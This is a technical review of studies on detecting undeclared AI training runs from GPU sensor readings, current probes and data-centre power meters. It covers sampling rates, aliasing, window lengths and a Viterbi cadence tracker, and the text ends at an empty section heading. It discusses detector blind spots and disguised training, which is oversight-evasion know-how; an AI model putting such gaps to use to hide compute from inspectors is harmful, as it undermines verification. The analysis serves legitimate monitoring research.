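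Earlier activity also affects temperature and reserved memory readings, no matter how the researchers define their features. A monitor that starts in the middle of a job would record the same effects, so they don't make the test unfair.

### Why levels can mislead

Inference can come to resemble training as its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte of memory traffic, rises. Suppose a language model stores each weight in four bytes and uses it in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or part of a word). If the GPU loads the weight to process a single token, it performs two calculations for four bytes, an intensity of 0.5. If it processes 1,000 tokens with the same load, the intensity rises to 500, ignoring other memory traffic.

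A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer token by token (decode). Training also processes many tokens at once, so it resembles prefill much more than decode.

Rahman and Tajdari measured this overlap on an H100 NVL with 286 configurations that weren't training. These were 115 configurations of language-model prefill, 95 of inference with convolutional image networks, 30 of decode, 19 of inference with vision transformers (image models built like language models), 18 that stored numbers at different precisions, and nine that ran only the forward pass. For comparison, Rahman and Tajdari ran a range of training jobs at 32-bit precision. Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35.3%) fell within the training jobs' range. They included prefill at 32-bit precision, which matched training almost exactly, and convolutional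 networks processing larger batches of images. Decode remained limited by memory.

The 35.3% depends on which configurations were tested, and Rahman and Tajdari chose difficult cases. It therefore doesn't estimate how much real inference resembles training. Large training runs also commonly use 16-bit numbers for most calculations, which could shift the range. The 35.3% isn't the classifier's false-alarm rate either. Arithmetic intensity is not one of the nine NVML signals, so the classifier has only mean power and mean utilization as rough substitutes.

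Power draw has a similar weakness. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. But the sensors don't measure how many tokens are processed, and inference on three times as many tokens in the same period could draw as much power as training.

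Rahman and Tajdari conclude from the overlap in arithmetic intensity that a detector needs information about timing. Their five-second result makes this less certain, since the classifier reached 98.15% with almost no timing information. One explanation is that nine levels together can separate jobs that a single level can't. For example, training has to store gradients (the calculated changes to the weights) as well as the weights, so it usually needs more memory than inference on the same model. Another explanation is that the test contained few difficult cases, since it had only 40 distinct inference workloads.

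Running the classifier on the 101 look-alike configurations with both five-second and 60-second windows would help decide between these explanations, but Rahman and Tajdari report no such test. They also do not report how window length affects the second stage of their two-stage classifier, which ignores levels. If the flat curve depends on levels, that stage should do noticeably worse at five seconds than at 60.

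### One sampling rate and small jobs

Rahman and Tajdari sampled all their runs at about 1 Hz and leave other rates to future work. Longer windows had both more observation time and more readings, so the sweep can't separate the effects of the two. Using their existing recordings, they could compare the accuracy from five readings spaced 12 seconds apart in each 60-second window with the accuracy from five consecutive readings. If levels carry most of the information, the two accuracies should be about equal, and one reading every 12 seconds might be enough for jobs like these. Testing rates above 1 Hz would require new recordings, and reading power more than about ten times a second would add little on GPUs whose sensors refresh no faster than that.

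The longest windows may also come from a slightly different set of runs, because a run shorter than 120 seconds can't fill a 120-second window. The average run lasted only about 167 seconds.

All the jobs ran on one to eight GPUs in a single computer. Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of their success with multi-GPU training to its distinctive traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. None of the nine signals measures that traffic, so the classifier could have detected it only through its effects on signals such as power and utilization. Those effects may differ when thousands of GPUs communicate over a network.

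Large jobs also take longer to start. ByteDance's larger jobs typically spent six or seven minutes loading, and even a 120-second window during that time would contain no training to detect.

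## Current probes that take thousands to millions of samples a second

The power sensors in recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs produce about ten new values a second, too few to follow many changes in power draw. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) includes a recording of the current into a GPU's motherboard during the training of GPT-2, an early language model. Around a checkpoint, the current fell from near its peak to almost nothing within milliseconds. To capture such changes, researchers can clamp a probe around the cable that supplies the GPU and take thousands or millions of readings a second.

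With an external probe, an inspector also doesn't have to rely on the owner's software, which reads the built-in sensors and, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, could report false values. The inspector can own the probe and read it directly, but needs physical access to the machine.

### How a clamp around a cable measures current

Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson both used a Rogowski coil, a thin wire wound into a long spiral and looped around the cable. *Comparative Analysis of Additional Measurement Error Introduced by Inductive Current Transformers* traces the formal description of the principle to the physicists Walter Rogowski and Wilhelm Steinhaus in 1912. When the current I in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and induces a voltage in the coil:

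v = M × dI/dt,

where M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape. A circuit called an integrator adds up this voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. Nobody has to cut the cable, and the coil has no iron core that a large current could saturate.

A constant current induces no voltage, so the coil can't measure it. Slow changes are also hard to measure, because a sine-wave current with amplitude A and frequency f induces a voltage with amplitude 2πfMA, which shrinks as the frequency falls. *Current Sensor Integration Issues with Wide-Bandgap Power Converters* lists constant and very slowly changing currents as undetectable for this type of sensor.

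The probe in both GPU studies covers 34 Hz to 30 million Hz. If its response falls off below 34 Hz like that of a first-order high-pass filter, it keeps 99% of a 200 Hz swing but less than 3% of the swing from a 0.9 Hz training cycle. An H100's built-in sensor can record that cycle with ten readings a second.

The cycle can still be found indirectly, because a GPU's current contains a fast ripple whose size depends on what the GPU is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp divided each recording into two-millisecond frames and measured the size of the ripple in each by calculating the root-mean-square (RMS) current, which is the square root of the average squared reading. The resulting series, called the envelope, has 500 values a second. If the ripple is large during the forward and backward passes and small during the optimizer update, the envelope rises and falls once per iteration, even though the probe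 has removed the slow swing itself.

The probe gives one signal instead of the nine that Rahman and Tajdari read once a second. It doesn't show memory use, chip temperature or clock frequency, and it can't measure mean power. It may also miss the current that a GPU on a plug-in card draws through its motherboard slot, which Kimpson lists as a limitation. The slot supplies up to 75 watts, and cables supply the rest, which can be several hundred watts.

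The probe that van der Vlugt and colleagues built takes 20,000 readings a second and avoids some of these losses. Its Hall sensors respond to the strength of a magnetic field as well as to changes in it, so they also measure constant current. The probe measures voltage on every supply line too, because power is voltage times current and voltage shifts under load. A modified adapter under the card routes the slot's supply through the sensors. The parts for a complete set cost less than €100, but installing it takes more work than clamping a coil around a cable, because someone has to remove the card and insert the adapter.

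### 930 recordings of one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a single H200, a data-centre GPU, for five seconds at a time. They first tried 100 million readings a second and found little in the signal above 1 million Hz, so they used about ten million for the main experiment. The recordings fall into three classes:

- **Training, 510 recordings.** They trained 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights in three ways: updating every weight, updating a small set of added weights, and processing several small batches before each update. They made ten recordings of each combination.
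- **Inference, 170 recordings.** These are ten recordings of each of the same 17 models.
- **Other work, 250 recordings.** These are ten recordings each of 24 basic computations, such as sorting and Fourier transforms, and of the idle GPU.

The inference recordings contain only prefill, the stage that most resembles training, and use the same batch size as the model's training runs. This makes the test harder than it would be with ordinary chatbot traffic. The test is easy in other ways, because each program ran on a single GPU in a continuous loop, so the recordings contain no loading, checkpoints, pauses between requests or exchange of results with other GPUs.

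They calculated 30 features from each recording, none of which depends on the overall size of the signal. Fourteen give the share of the signal's power in successive frequency bands from 20 Hz to 8 MHz, and eight describe the shape of the spectrum. The last eight come from the signal's envelope and include how often it repeats and how much of the time the GPU is quiet. A random forest classifies each recording as AI work or not, and a second separates training from inference.

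They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all recordings of a model in the same fold, so they always tested the classifier on models it hadn't seen. They repeated this with four different divisions and two random seeds. The classifier averaged about 97% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for labelling every recording "training".

### Lowering the rate from ten million to 38,000

Gargiulo and Kulp halved the sampling rate eight times and repeated the whole test at each rate. They dropped frequency bands above the new Nyquist frequency, which reduced the number of features from 30 to 24. The table adds the Nyquist frequency and the average number of misclassified recordings that each accuracy implies.

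| Readings per second | Nyquist frequency | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Errors among 930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,766,000 | 4,883 kHz | 0.966 | 0.955 | 32 |
| 4,883,000 | 2,441 kHz | 0.970 | 0.961 | 28 |
| 2,441,000 | 1,221 kHz | 0.966 | 0.955 | 32 |
| 1,221,000 | 610 kHz | 0.958 | 0.944 | 39 |
| 610,000 | 305 kHz | 0.968 | 0.959 | 30 |
| 305,000 | 153 kHz | 0.961 | 0.948 | 36 |
| 153,000 | 76 kHz | 0.949 | 0.930 | 47 |
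| 76,000 | 38 kHz | 0.921 | 0.901 | 73 |
| 38,000 | 19 kHz | 0.946 | 0.928 | 50 |

Keeping only one reading in 256 lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Accuracy dipped at 76,000 readings a second, probably because the features at that rate happened to suit the forest less well. The recording at 38,000 readings a second can't contain more information, because it comes from the same original and keeps a narrower range of frequencies. The ten recordings of one model doing one task are probably very similar, so the forest may get all ten right or all ten wrong. Ten recordings make up 1.1 points of accuracy, so misclassifying four more of the 93 combinations of model and task would account for nearly all of the 4.5-point gap between the dip and the top rate.

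The lowest sampling rates in the table may still cause a small but real loss of accuracy. The three lowest rates have the three lowest accuracies, which would happen one time in 84 if the order were random. Those accuracies average 0.939, compared with 0.965 for the six higher rates.

Other details of the analysis can matter more than the rate. Kimpson downloaded the same recordings, reduced them to 200,000 readings a second and repeated the test with 25 similar features. The macro-F1 was 0.891 (range 0.845 to 0.945), compared with 0.948 and 0.930 in the original analysis at the two nearest rates.

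So little was lost because almost all of the signal's power lies below 20 kHz. The share above 20 kHz is 0.41% during the forward pass, 0.45% during the backward pass, 1.47% during the optimizer update and 0.39% during inference. These are medians over recordings of AI work, so they don't rule out useful high-frequency differences among the other programs. The three phases of training differ most below 200 Hz. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute the update's distinct spectrum to the speed of the GPU's memory. They expect this to limit the update, leaving the arithmetic units less busy and the current quieter than in the two passes.

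The lowest rate in the sweep, 38,000 readings a second, has a Nyquist frequency of 19 kHz, so the sweep never removed the frequencies that separate the phases best. Recording 200 Hz at its true frequency takes just over 400 readings a second. Six more halvings would have lowered the rate to about 600 readings a second, and a seventh would have taken it below that limit. The sweep therefore doesn't show what happens at 1,000 readings a second, let alone at one. Each two-millisecond frame of the envelope contains about 76 readings at the lowest rate tested, but would contain only one at 500 readings a second, which is too few to measure the size of a ripple.

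An inspector could use a probe that takes 38,000 readings a second and produces 1/256 as much data as the original recordings.

### A window must contain a whole update

Inference has no optimizer update, so the update is the clearest sign of training. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. Updates are further apart when the GPU processes several batches before each one. They normally used four batches per update, but for three of the models they used two or three so that a complete cycle would fit into five seconds no matter when the recording began. These shortened cycles lasted between 1.06 and 1.24 seconds.

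If updates begin every P seconds and each lasts u seconds, a window must be at least P + u seconds long to guarantee that it contains a complete update. In the worst case, the window opens just after an update begins. The next update starts almost P seconds later and takes u seconds to finish.

Large training runs can exceed this limit, because some language models have iterations of up to ten seconds. If the update takes 0.2 seconds of a ten-second iteration, a five-second window that starts at a random moment contains a complete update only 48% of the time. The 97% accuracy therefore doesn't apply to such a run, even if everything else were the same. To be sure of capturing a complete update, the inspector would need a window of at least 10.2 seconds, or would have to combine several shorter ones.

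A longer window makes it more likely that an update falls inside, but it can also bury the update among other readings. Most of the 30 features describe the whole five seconds at once. In one set of test recordings, the update took up only about 1% of the window, or 50 milliseconds, and the forests missed many of these recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for a single brief dip:

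1. Calculate the RMS current in frames of half a millisecond.
2. Smooth this series with a moving average of 20 milliseconds.
3. Calculate the depth of the lowest point, 1 − (lowest smoothed value / median of the unsmoothed series).
4. Label the recording as training if the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the power around the lowest point is below 10 kHz.

The last condition excludes moments when the GPU is idle, because the remaining signal is then mostly high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone. The median depth in these recordings was about 0.68, well above the rule's thresholds of 0.32 to 0.47.

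The following table shows how averaging would affect such a dip if it lasted 50 milliseconds at a constant depth of 68% in an otherwise steady signal.

| Length of the average | Largest drop in the average |
|---|---|
| 20 ms | 68% |
| 100 ms | 34% |
| 1 s | 3.4% |
| 5 s | 0.7% |

A drop of 0.7% would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between recordings, while a drop of 68% is unmistakable. With the rule, a detector that had caught between 48% and 88% of these recordings caught at least 98%. The rule added no false alarms among the 930 original recordings, but Gargiulo and Kulp had used those recordings to choose a threshold that would add none.

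A built-in sensor could miss the same dip. The H100's sensor measures for 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond dip has a 75% chance of overlapping a measurement. A program that polls the sensor once a second collects only one measurement in ten, which reduces the chance of recording any of the dip to 7.5%.

The longer the inspector searches for brief events, the more often some harmless interruption will look like an update. Five seconds contain 250 separate stretches of 20 milliseconds, and a day contains more than four million.

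### Watching continuously

Each five-second recording in the 2026 test contained only one kind of work, but a monitor also has to detect when the work changes. Kimpson tested this with 23.4 hours of current recordings from an H200, taken at 199,808 readings a second.

The main detector in the study is an isolation forest, a method that scores how unusual a case is by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. Kimpson fitted it only to permitted work (prefill, token-by-token decoding and an idle GPU), with no examples of training. It flags any window that looks unlike the permitted work. For comparison, Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier design, which is fitted to examples of training.

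The monitor examines five-second windows that start one second apart. It uses the alarm rule of three flagged windows out of five. On the day reserved for testing, the GPU ran inference interrupted by 192 episodes of training, which lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The recordings cut four episodes short, and both detectors caught all of the other 188.

The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds, less than the length of a window. If the three flagged windows were consecutive, the first ended two seconds before the alarm and contained only about one second of training, a fifth of its length, which was evidently enough to make it look unusual.

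Forty-seven of the 188 episodes began while an alarm was on. An alarm ends only after five unflagged windows, so it can still be on when the next episode starts. Kimpson counted such episodes as detected only if the monitor had flagged few of the windows between episodes, and calculated the delay using the episodes that set off a new alarm.

Because the windows overlap, one odd second appears in five consecutive windows and can set off an alarm by itself under the three-of-five rule. This helps the monitor catch short episodes, but the rule protects less well against false alarms than it would with separate windows. Stricter and looser rules, from two of three windows to five of five, also caught all 188 episodes.

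The isolation forest raised no false alarms in 28.5 minutes of decoding and one in 8.35 hours of idling. The classifier raised three during the same decoding and none during idling. Half an hour is too short to establish a low rate, so the upper limit of Kimpson's 95% range for the isolation forest during decoding is 6.3 false alarms an hour, or about 150 a day for each GPU.

An alarm from the isolation forest is also less specific than one from a classifier. It shows only that the GPU is doing something outside the permitted list, which may not be training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared scientific-style computations, and 99.97% of the time when the GPU was idle and idling had been left off the list.

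Observation time matters for both the window and the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson fitted a detector to ten windows spread over about four minutes of decoding. It flagged 11% of the remaining windows from the same run and 29% of decoding windows from other days. The main detector, fitted to longer recordings from several days, flagged 0.6% of decoding windows on the test day. The two detectors used different rules for setting the threshold, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that a few minutes on one day don't capture how much ordinary work varies.

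All the AI work in this study used one small model with 168 million weights, but there is some evidence that the results extend to larger ones. Kimpson fitted a classifier to the undisguised recordings of Gargiulo and Kulp, whose models were at least 20 times larger, and applied it to the new data. It flagged all the ordinary training windows, none of the decoding windows and 2.4% of the prefill windows. However, both studies used the same model of GPU, and neither tested one probe on several GPUs.

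### Aliasing when the GPU is idle

At 199,808 readings a second, the Nyquist frequency is about 100 kHz, and the equipment had no filter to stop faster signals from aliasing. Kimpson measured the effect of aliasing by recording short bursts at 100 million readings a second. During training, 99.3% of the signal's variance was below 20 kHz, and aliasing added at most 0.32% to the variance in the recorded range.

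When the GPU was idle, the aliased part could be up to 13 times as large as the genuine signal, because little genuine signal remained. A tone like the 500 kHz one that Gargiulo and Kulp found in an idle GPU can cause such aliasing. The nearest multiple of the sampling rate is 599,424 Hz, so a tone of exactly 500 kHz would appear at 99.4 kHz, the difference between the two.

The monitor could still recognize idling, because the same equipment produced the same false frequencies each time. A verifier who replaced the equipment, added a filter or changed the sampling rate might have to record the permitted work again, because the false frequencies could change. At 250,000 readings a second, for instance, the 500 kHz tone would appear at 0 Hz.

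### Two earlier studies at lower rates

The 2026 decimation test went down to 38,000 readings a second, and no experiment has extended it below that rate. Two older studies identified programs from power measurements at much lower rates, but both used CPUs and measured at the mains supply, so their scores can't be added to the table for the H200.

*Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) reports work done from 2015 to 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where one meter measured the power supply to a rack of 36 computers. The meter took 512 readings in each cycle of the 60 Hz mains, or 30,720 a second, but stored only 120 RMS values a second, each summarizing 256 readings. The stored record therefore had a Nyquist frequency of 60 Hz, which is too low to cover much of the frequency range in which the H200's training phases differ.

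They ran 12 benchmark programs about 50 times each and divided the recordings into windows. A random forest worked best with two-second windows of 240 values, taken in groups of four. It received a separate set of features for each window, so a brief event could strongly change one set instead of being averaged over all eight seconds. The groups also preserved the order of events across windows. Window length and group size made little difference, and overlapping the groups did not significantly improve the results.

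The choice of program mattered far more. The forest identified three programs perfectly when they ran alone, but it identified only 3% of the windows from a program called CG, which it confused with other programs. EP was also difficult because it drew a nearly constant current, leaving little pattern to recognize. The F1 scores for the ten programs with long enough recordings average 0.73. Copos and Peisert believed that taking more than 120 values a second would improve accuracy and help with short programs, but they didn't test this.

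Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the idea in 2021 on a single IBM computer in Germany, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*. They used four-second windows that started one second apart and combined them in pairs, so each decision drew on five seconds of data. They describe the window length as a compromise between capturing a full cycle of a slow pattern and keeping the contents simple enough for a few summary features to describe. Several combinations gave more than 95% accuracy in preliminary tests, and the researchers chose among them by processing speed, so four seconds may not be the most accurate length.

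In the final test, which split the data by whole runs, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 98% on six programs. It reached 85% on versions of the programs that divided the work among separate processes, with the number of processes varying from run to run.

The sampling rate behind these scores is uncertain. Köhler and colleagues say they set their meters to 200 Hz, but they also equate runs of roughly five minutes with 6,000 samples, which implies about 20 Hz. Green Coding's *PSU Energy*, the documentation for a program that reads the same meter chip, states that the chip averages power over multiples of 20 milliseconds. If the meters worked this way in the 2021 experiment, they produced at most 50 new values a second, and a program polling at 200 Hz would have recorded each value at least four times. A rate near 20 Hz fits both the sample count and the chip better than 200 Hz does. Checking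 the original recordings for repeated values, as with GPU sensors, could settle the question.

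## A data-centre power meter that fails below two samples a second

An inspector who can't clamp a probe to every GPU could put one power meter on the cable that supplies a rack or a whole building. The power supplies smooth out the fast ripple before it reaches that cable, but a large training run should still make the total power draw rise and fall about once a second. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested how often such a meter must sample, and over how long it can average its readings, for a detector to find that cycle. They had no recordings from a real data centre and simulated all their power traces, so their detection rates apply only to simulated data.

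### The simulated data centre

The model of training comes from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Each run has a rate chosen at random between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations per second. Each iteration spends 55% to 80% of its time computing at high power and the rest exchanging results at about 30% less power. Iteration length varies randomly by about 10%. Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements because nobody had released data from the newest large data centres.

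Kimpson and colleagues added a slower drift in the cadence. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run for tens of seconds to hours.

Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own simulation of it. Its power fluctuates randomly around half of the peak, at frequencies spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz. Short pulses, one every 12.5 seconds on average, represent new prompts being processed. No single frequency dominates, because a serving system adds and removes requests at every step. The researchers deliberately made these fluctuations large. In the frequency range that the detector searches, simulated inference varies more than training does, but its variation is spread out instead of concentrated at one frequency.

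In the training traces, one dominant run accounts for 90% of the peak computing power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models to new tasks, share the last 5%. In the comparison traces, inference replaces the dominant run, but the eight small jobs remain. The detector therefore has to identify a large training run in a building where some training is going on even when the large run is absent.

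### Following a cadence that moves

A simple detector that looks for one sharp peak in the spectrum of the whole five-minute trace found 98% of the simulated runs when the cadence didn't drift. It found 59% when the cadence drifted with a standard deviation of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz, because a drifting cadence spreads its power over many frequencies.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a peak as it moves. At 20 readings a second, it works as follows:

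1. Cut the 300-second trace into frames of 16 seconds, each starting eight seconds after the last. This gives 36 frames.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A 16-second frame sorts frequencies into bins 1/16 Hz (0.0625 Hz) wide. Keep the 23 bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide every bin by the median of the 23 bins in its frame, then take the natural logarithm. A bin at the median scores 0, and a bin 7.4 times as high scores 2. Because of this division, a general increase in fluctuations doesn't look like a cadence.
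4. Choose one bin in each frame so that the resulting path has the highest total score, after subtracting a penalty each time the path changes bins.

The path's final score is

V = (1/N) max [ Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and L(kⱼ, j) is the score of that bin from step 3. The penalty λ is 1 for each bin of movement. The maximum is over all possible paths, and the second sum starts at the second frame.

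Suppose a cadence scores 2 in every frame, and over four frames it stays in bin 10 for two frames and then moves to bin 11. A path that follows it scores (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 1)/4 = 1.75. If bin 10 drops to 0 once the cadence moves, a path that stays there scores only 1. Moving to a chance peak five bins away would subtract five points, so the best path does not include the peak unless it is very strong. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly by processing the frames in order and keeping only the best path to each bin.

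Every trace has a best path, even one that contains only noise. In one published example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues estimated that threshold from 200 traces that contained no large training run. They wanted a 1% false-alarm rate, so they allowed at most two of those traces to score above it. With so few traces, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%.

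The detector found every run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz.

A longer frame measures a steady cadence more precisely but blurs a changing one. A frame of D seconds has frequency bins 1/D hertz wide. If the cadence changes by r hertz every second, it moves by rD hertz during the frame, so it smears across more than one bin when rD is greater than 1/D, or equivalently when r is greater than 1/D².

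| Frame length | Width of a bin | Drift that crosses one bin within a frame |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 0.125 Hz | 0.94 Hz a minute |
| 16 s | 0.063 Hz | 0.23 Hz a minute |
| 32 s | 0.031 Hz | 0.06 Hz a minute |
| 64 s | 0.016 Hz | 0.015 Hz a minute |

Doubling the frame length halves the bin width but cuts the tolerable drift to a quarter. Random variation between iterations would also spread the power of a 1 Hz cadence across several bins if they were narrower than about 0.06 Hz.

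### Why two readings a second work and one does not

Kimpson and colleagues repeated the test at six sampling rates without averaging. The middle columns below follow from the aliasing rule and the detector's settings, which require at least 64 readings per frame.

| Readings per second | Where cadences of 0.5–1.5 Hz appear | Range the detector can search | Frame length | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
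| 20, 10 and 5 | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–1.7 Hz | 16 s | near 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5–1.0 Hz | 0.3–1.0 Hz | 32 s | near 1.0 |
| 1 | 0–0.5 Hz | 0.3–0.5 Hz | 64 s | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0–0.25 Hz | none | 128 s | chance |

At two readings a second, the Nyquist frequency is 1 Hz, so half of the possible cadences are too fast to appear at their true frequency. The detector still finds them because they alias to frequencies it searches. For example, a cadence of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz. The wrong frequency doesn't matter because the detector only needs a regular cycle.

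This works only if the meter has no anti-alias filter. A sharp filter set to 1 Hz would remove every cadence between 1.0 and 1.5 Hz, half of the simulated range, before the meter took its readings. A filtered meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to keep everything up to 1.7 Hz, the top of the search range. An inspector who used a better-filtered meter at two readings a second would therefore get worse results.

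At one reading a second, aliasing moves many cadences out of the search range. Only cadences of 0.5 to 0.7 Hz and 1.3 to 1.5 Hz appear between 0.3 and 0.5 Hz, the part of the search range that remains. These make up 40% of the simulated range, not far from the 33% of runs that the detector found. A cadence of 0.9 Hz, for example, appears at 0.1 Hz, below the search range. Searching lower frequencies might recover some of these runs, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this, and slow changes in other loads could cause more false alarms there. At half a reading a second, none of the search range remains, so the detector gives every trace a score of zero.

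The frames also became longer as the sampling rate fell, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rate. The simulated cadence probably had no slow drift in this test, because the model's default drift is zero. A 2 Hz meter, with its 32-second frames, might lose more runs to drift than a 20 Hz meter.

One reading a second can still be enough for other methods, such as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which uses nine signals from inside each GPU. A detector can also use slower events. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) simulated three data centres that share a training job, so that their power changes together for 10 to 30 seconds at a time. Their method measures how much of the variation in one-second readings is common to the three substations. It doesn't need to record the cadence, but it works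 only if the job spans several metered sites. A slow meter still measures total energy, but knowing the total only weakly limits the amount of hidden computation, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

### Averages longer than half a second

Fast sampling doesn't help if the meter averages each reading over too long a period. At 20 readings a second, the detection rate was 0.94 when each reading was the mean of the preceding half-second, and 0.32 when it was the mean of the preceding second. With 200 training traces for each setting, the standard errors are about 0.02 and 0.03, so the drop is too large to be due to chance.

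The averaging formula explains most of the failure. A half-second mean keeps 90% of the height of a 0.5 Hz cycle, 64% at 1 Hz and 30% at 1.5 Hz. A one-second mean keeps 64% at 0.5 Hz, none at 1 Hz and 21% at 1.5 Hz. Averaging probably also makes inference look more like training. A one-second mean keeps 86% of the height of fluctuations at 0.3 Hz but removes those at 1 Hz, so the lowest-frequency bins rise above the frame's median. A path through those bins then scores well even without a cadence, so the threshold has to rise too.

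The detector worked at every tested setting with at least two readings a second and an averaging window of half a second or less. A meter that stored half-second averages twice a second would just meet both conditions.

Many existing power records fall short of two samples a second. The default power reading on an H100 is a one-second average, and the rack meters in at least one large AI cluster are similar. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. The power supply in each rack measures power every 100 milliseconds, which would be fast enough, but then averages the measurements over one second. Meta's monitoring system logs that average only every few seconds. An inspector who received these logs could not find a 1 Hz cadence in them, even though the power supply briefly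 held the measurements needed to show it.

Grid operators study disturbances with faster, synchronized meters that report 30 or 60 times a second, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*. Such meters recorded the 0.40 Hz cycle in Dominion's yearlong record, and engineers at first mistook the cycle for instability in the grid.

The wiring and power supplies between the GPUs and the meter can also weaken the cadence. Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that suppresses a band of frequencies. Removing half the signal at the centre of the band lowered the detection rate by at most 0.02, but removing 90% or more near 1.0 to 1.2 Hz lowered it to between 0.45 and 0.63.

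### Shorter traces and longer watches

The meter tests all used 300-second traces, so they don't show whether shorter traces would be enough for the detector. In a separate test, described in an appendix, Kimpson and colleagues varied the trace length and still separated training from inference perfectly. However, that test used classifiers that combine several measurements, not the path score alone, and each trace contained a single job with no smaller ones in the background. The appendix doesn't give the trace lengths.

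A shorter trace would give the detector far fewer frames to average. At 20 readings a second, a 60-second trace contains six frames instead of 36. At two readings a second, it contains only two, so a chance peak in either one would strongly affect the average.

Over a longer period, an inspector can combine the scores of successive five-minute windows. Counting single alarms would not work well, because a 1% false-alarm rate produces about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues used a running test instead:

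1. Compare the window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run. If m of them score at least as high, set p = (1 + m)/5001.
2. Convert this to a weight, e = 1/(2√p). An unusually high score gives a weight above 1, and an ordinary score usually gives a weight below 1.
3. Multiply the weights of all windows so far, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

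A window that scores higher than all 5,000 simulated ones has a weight of about 35. Two in a row give a product of about 1,250, so the inspector gets an alarm after ten minutes. A window with a middling score has a weight of 0.71 and reduces the product. When there is no large training run, the weights average no more than 1. If the windows are independent, this keeps the chance of a false alarm below one in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms. At most two were expected, but the difference is well within chance. Kimpson and colleagues applied the combined test only to training that its operator had tried to disguise, and it caught most of those runs within a day.

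A real data centre could produce more false alarms than this. If one harmless job with a regular cycle ran for a week, it would raise the score of every window, and the test would count each one as new evidence.

Combining windows helps when each one contains weak evidence, but it can't restore a cadence that the meter has removed. At one reading every two seconds, all windows score zero with or without training, so p is 1, every weight is 0.5, and their product halves every five minutes.

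Observing for longer would not improve the 33% detection rate at one reading a second much either. A run at a steady 0.9 Hz appears at 0.1 Hz in every window, which is outside the search range. The detector would probably find roughly the same third of runs each time and miss the others unless their cadence drifted. If each window instead had an independent 33% chance of detecting a run, ten windows would detect 98% of runs.

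### Real inference and slower training

The least tested part of the model is its assumption that inference has no steady cadence. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) gives some support for this assumption, reporting that AI training causes repeated, facility-wide power swings and that inference does not create similar electrical patterns.

Measurements of single computers are less reassuring. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sampled the power draw of computers with four H100s each, taking a reading every 0.1 seconds. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculated the spectra of five of these recordings. The inference recordings had a peak at a period of about 0.75 seconds (1.3 Hz), which is inside the detector's search range. Training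 repeated every 10 to 13 seconds (about 0.08 to 0.1 Hz), which is below that range. In these recordings, therefore, inference rather than training repeated at a frequency where the detector expects training.

Such a cycle might not show up at the scale of a building. Variations faster than once a second made up less than 1% of the variance in GPU power in every recording, and the power draw of thousands of separate inference servers would not rise and fall together. The 1% may be too low, though, because if the software read the H100's default one-second average, the averaging would have reduced a 1.3 Hz cycle to about a fifth of its height. The detector also compares each bin with the rest of its frame, so even a small cycle can score well if little else is varying.

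The slow training cycle may be unusual too. The dataset includes fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model with much of its data held in the host computers' memory, which saves GPU memory but probably makes each iteration longer. Large training jobs can have slow cycles, though. In the production trace that *EasyRider* uses to test its hardware, the largest dips come about 22 seconds apart.

A 16-second frame is too short to contain a full 22-second cycle. The detector could search for slower cadences with longer frames, but the cadence would then have to stay steady for longer. The meter could also be slower, since a ten-second cycle needs only slightly more than one reading every five seconds. The limit of two readings a second therefore applies to cadences near 1 Hz, and a training run with longer iterations would have a lower limit.

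### Harmless loads with a regular cycle

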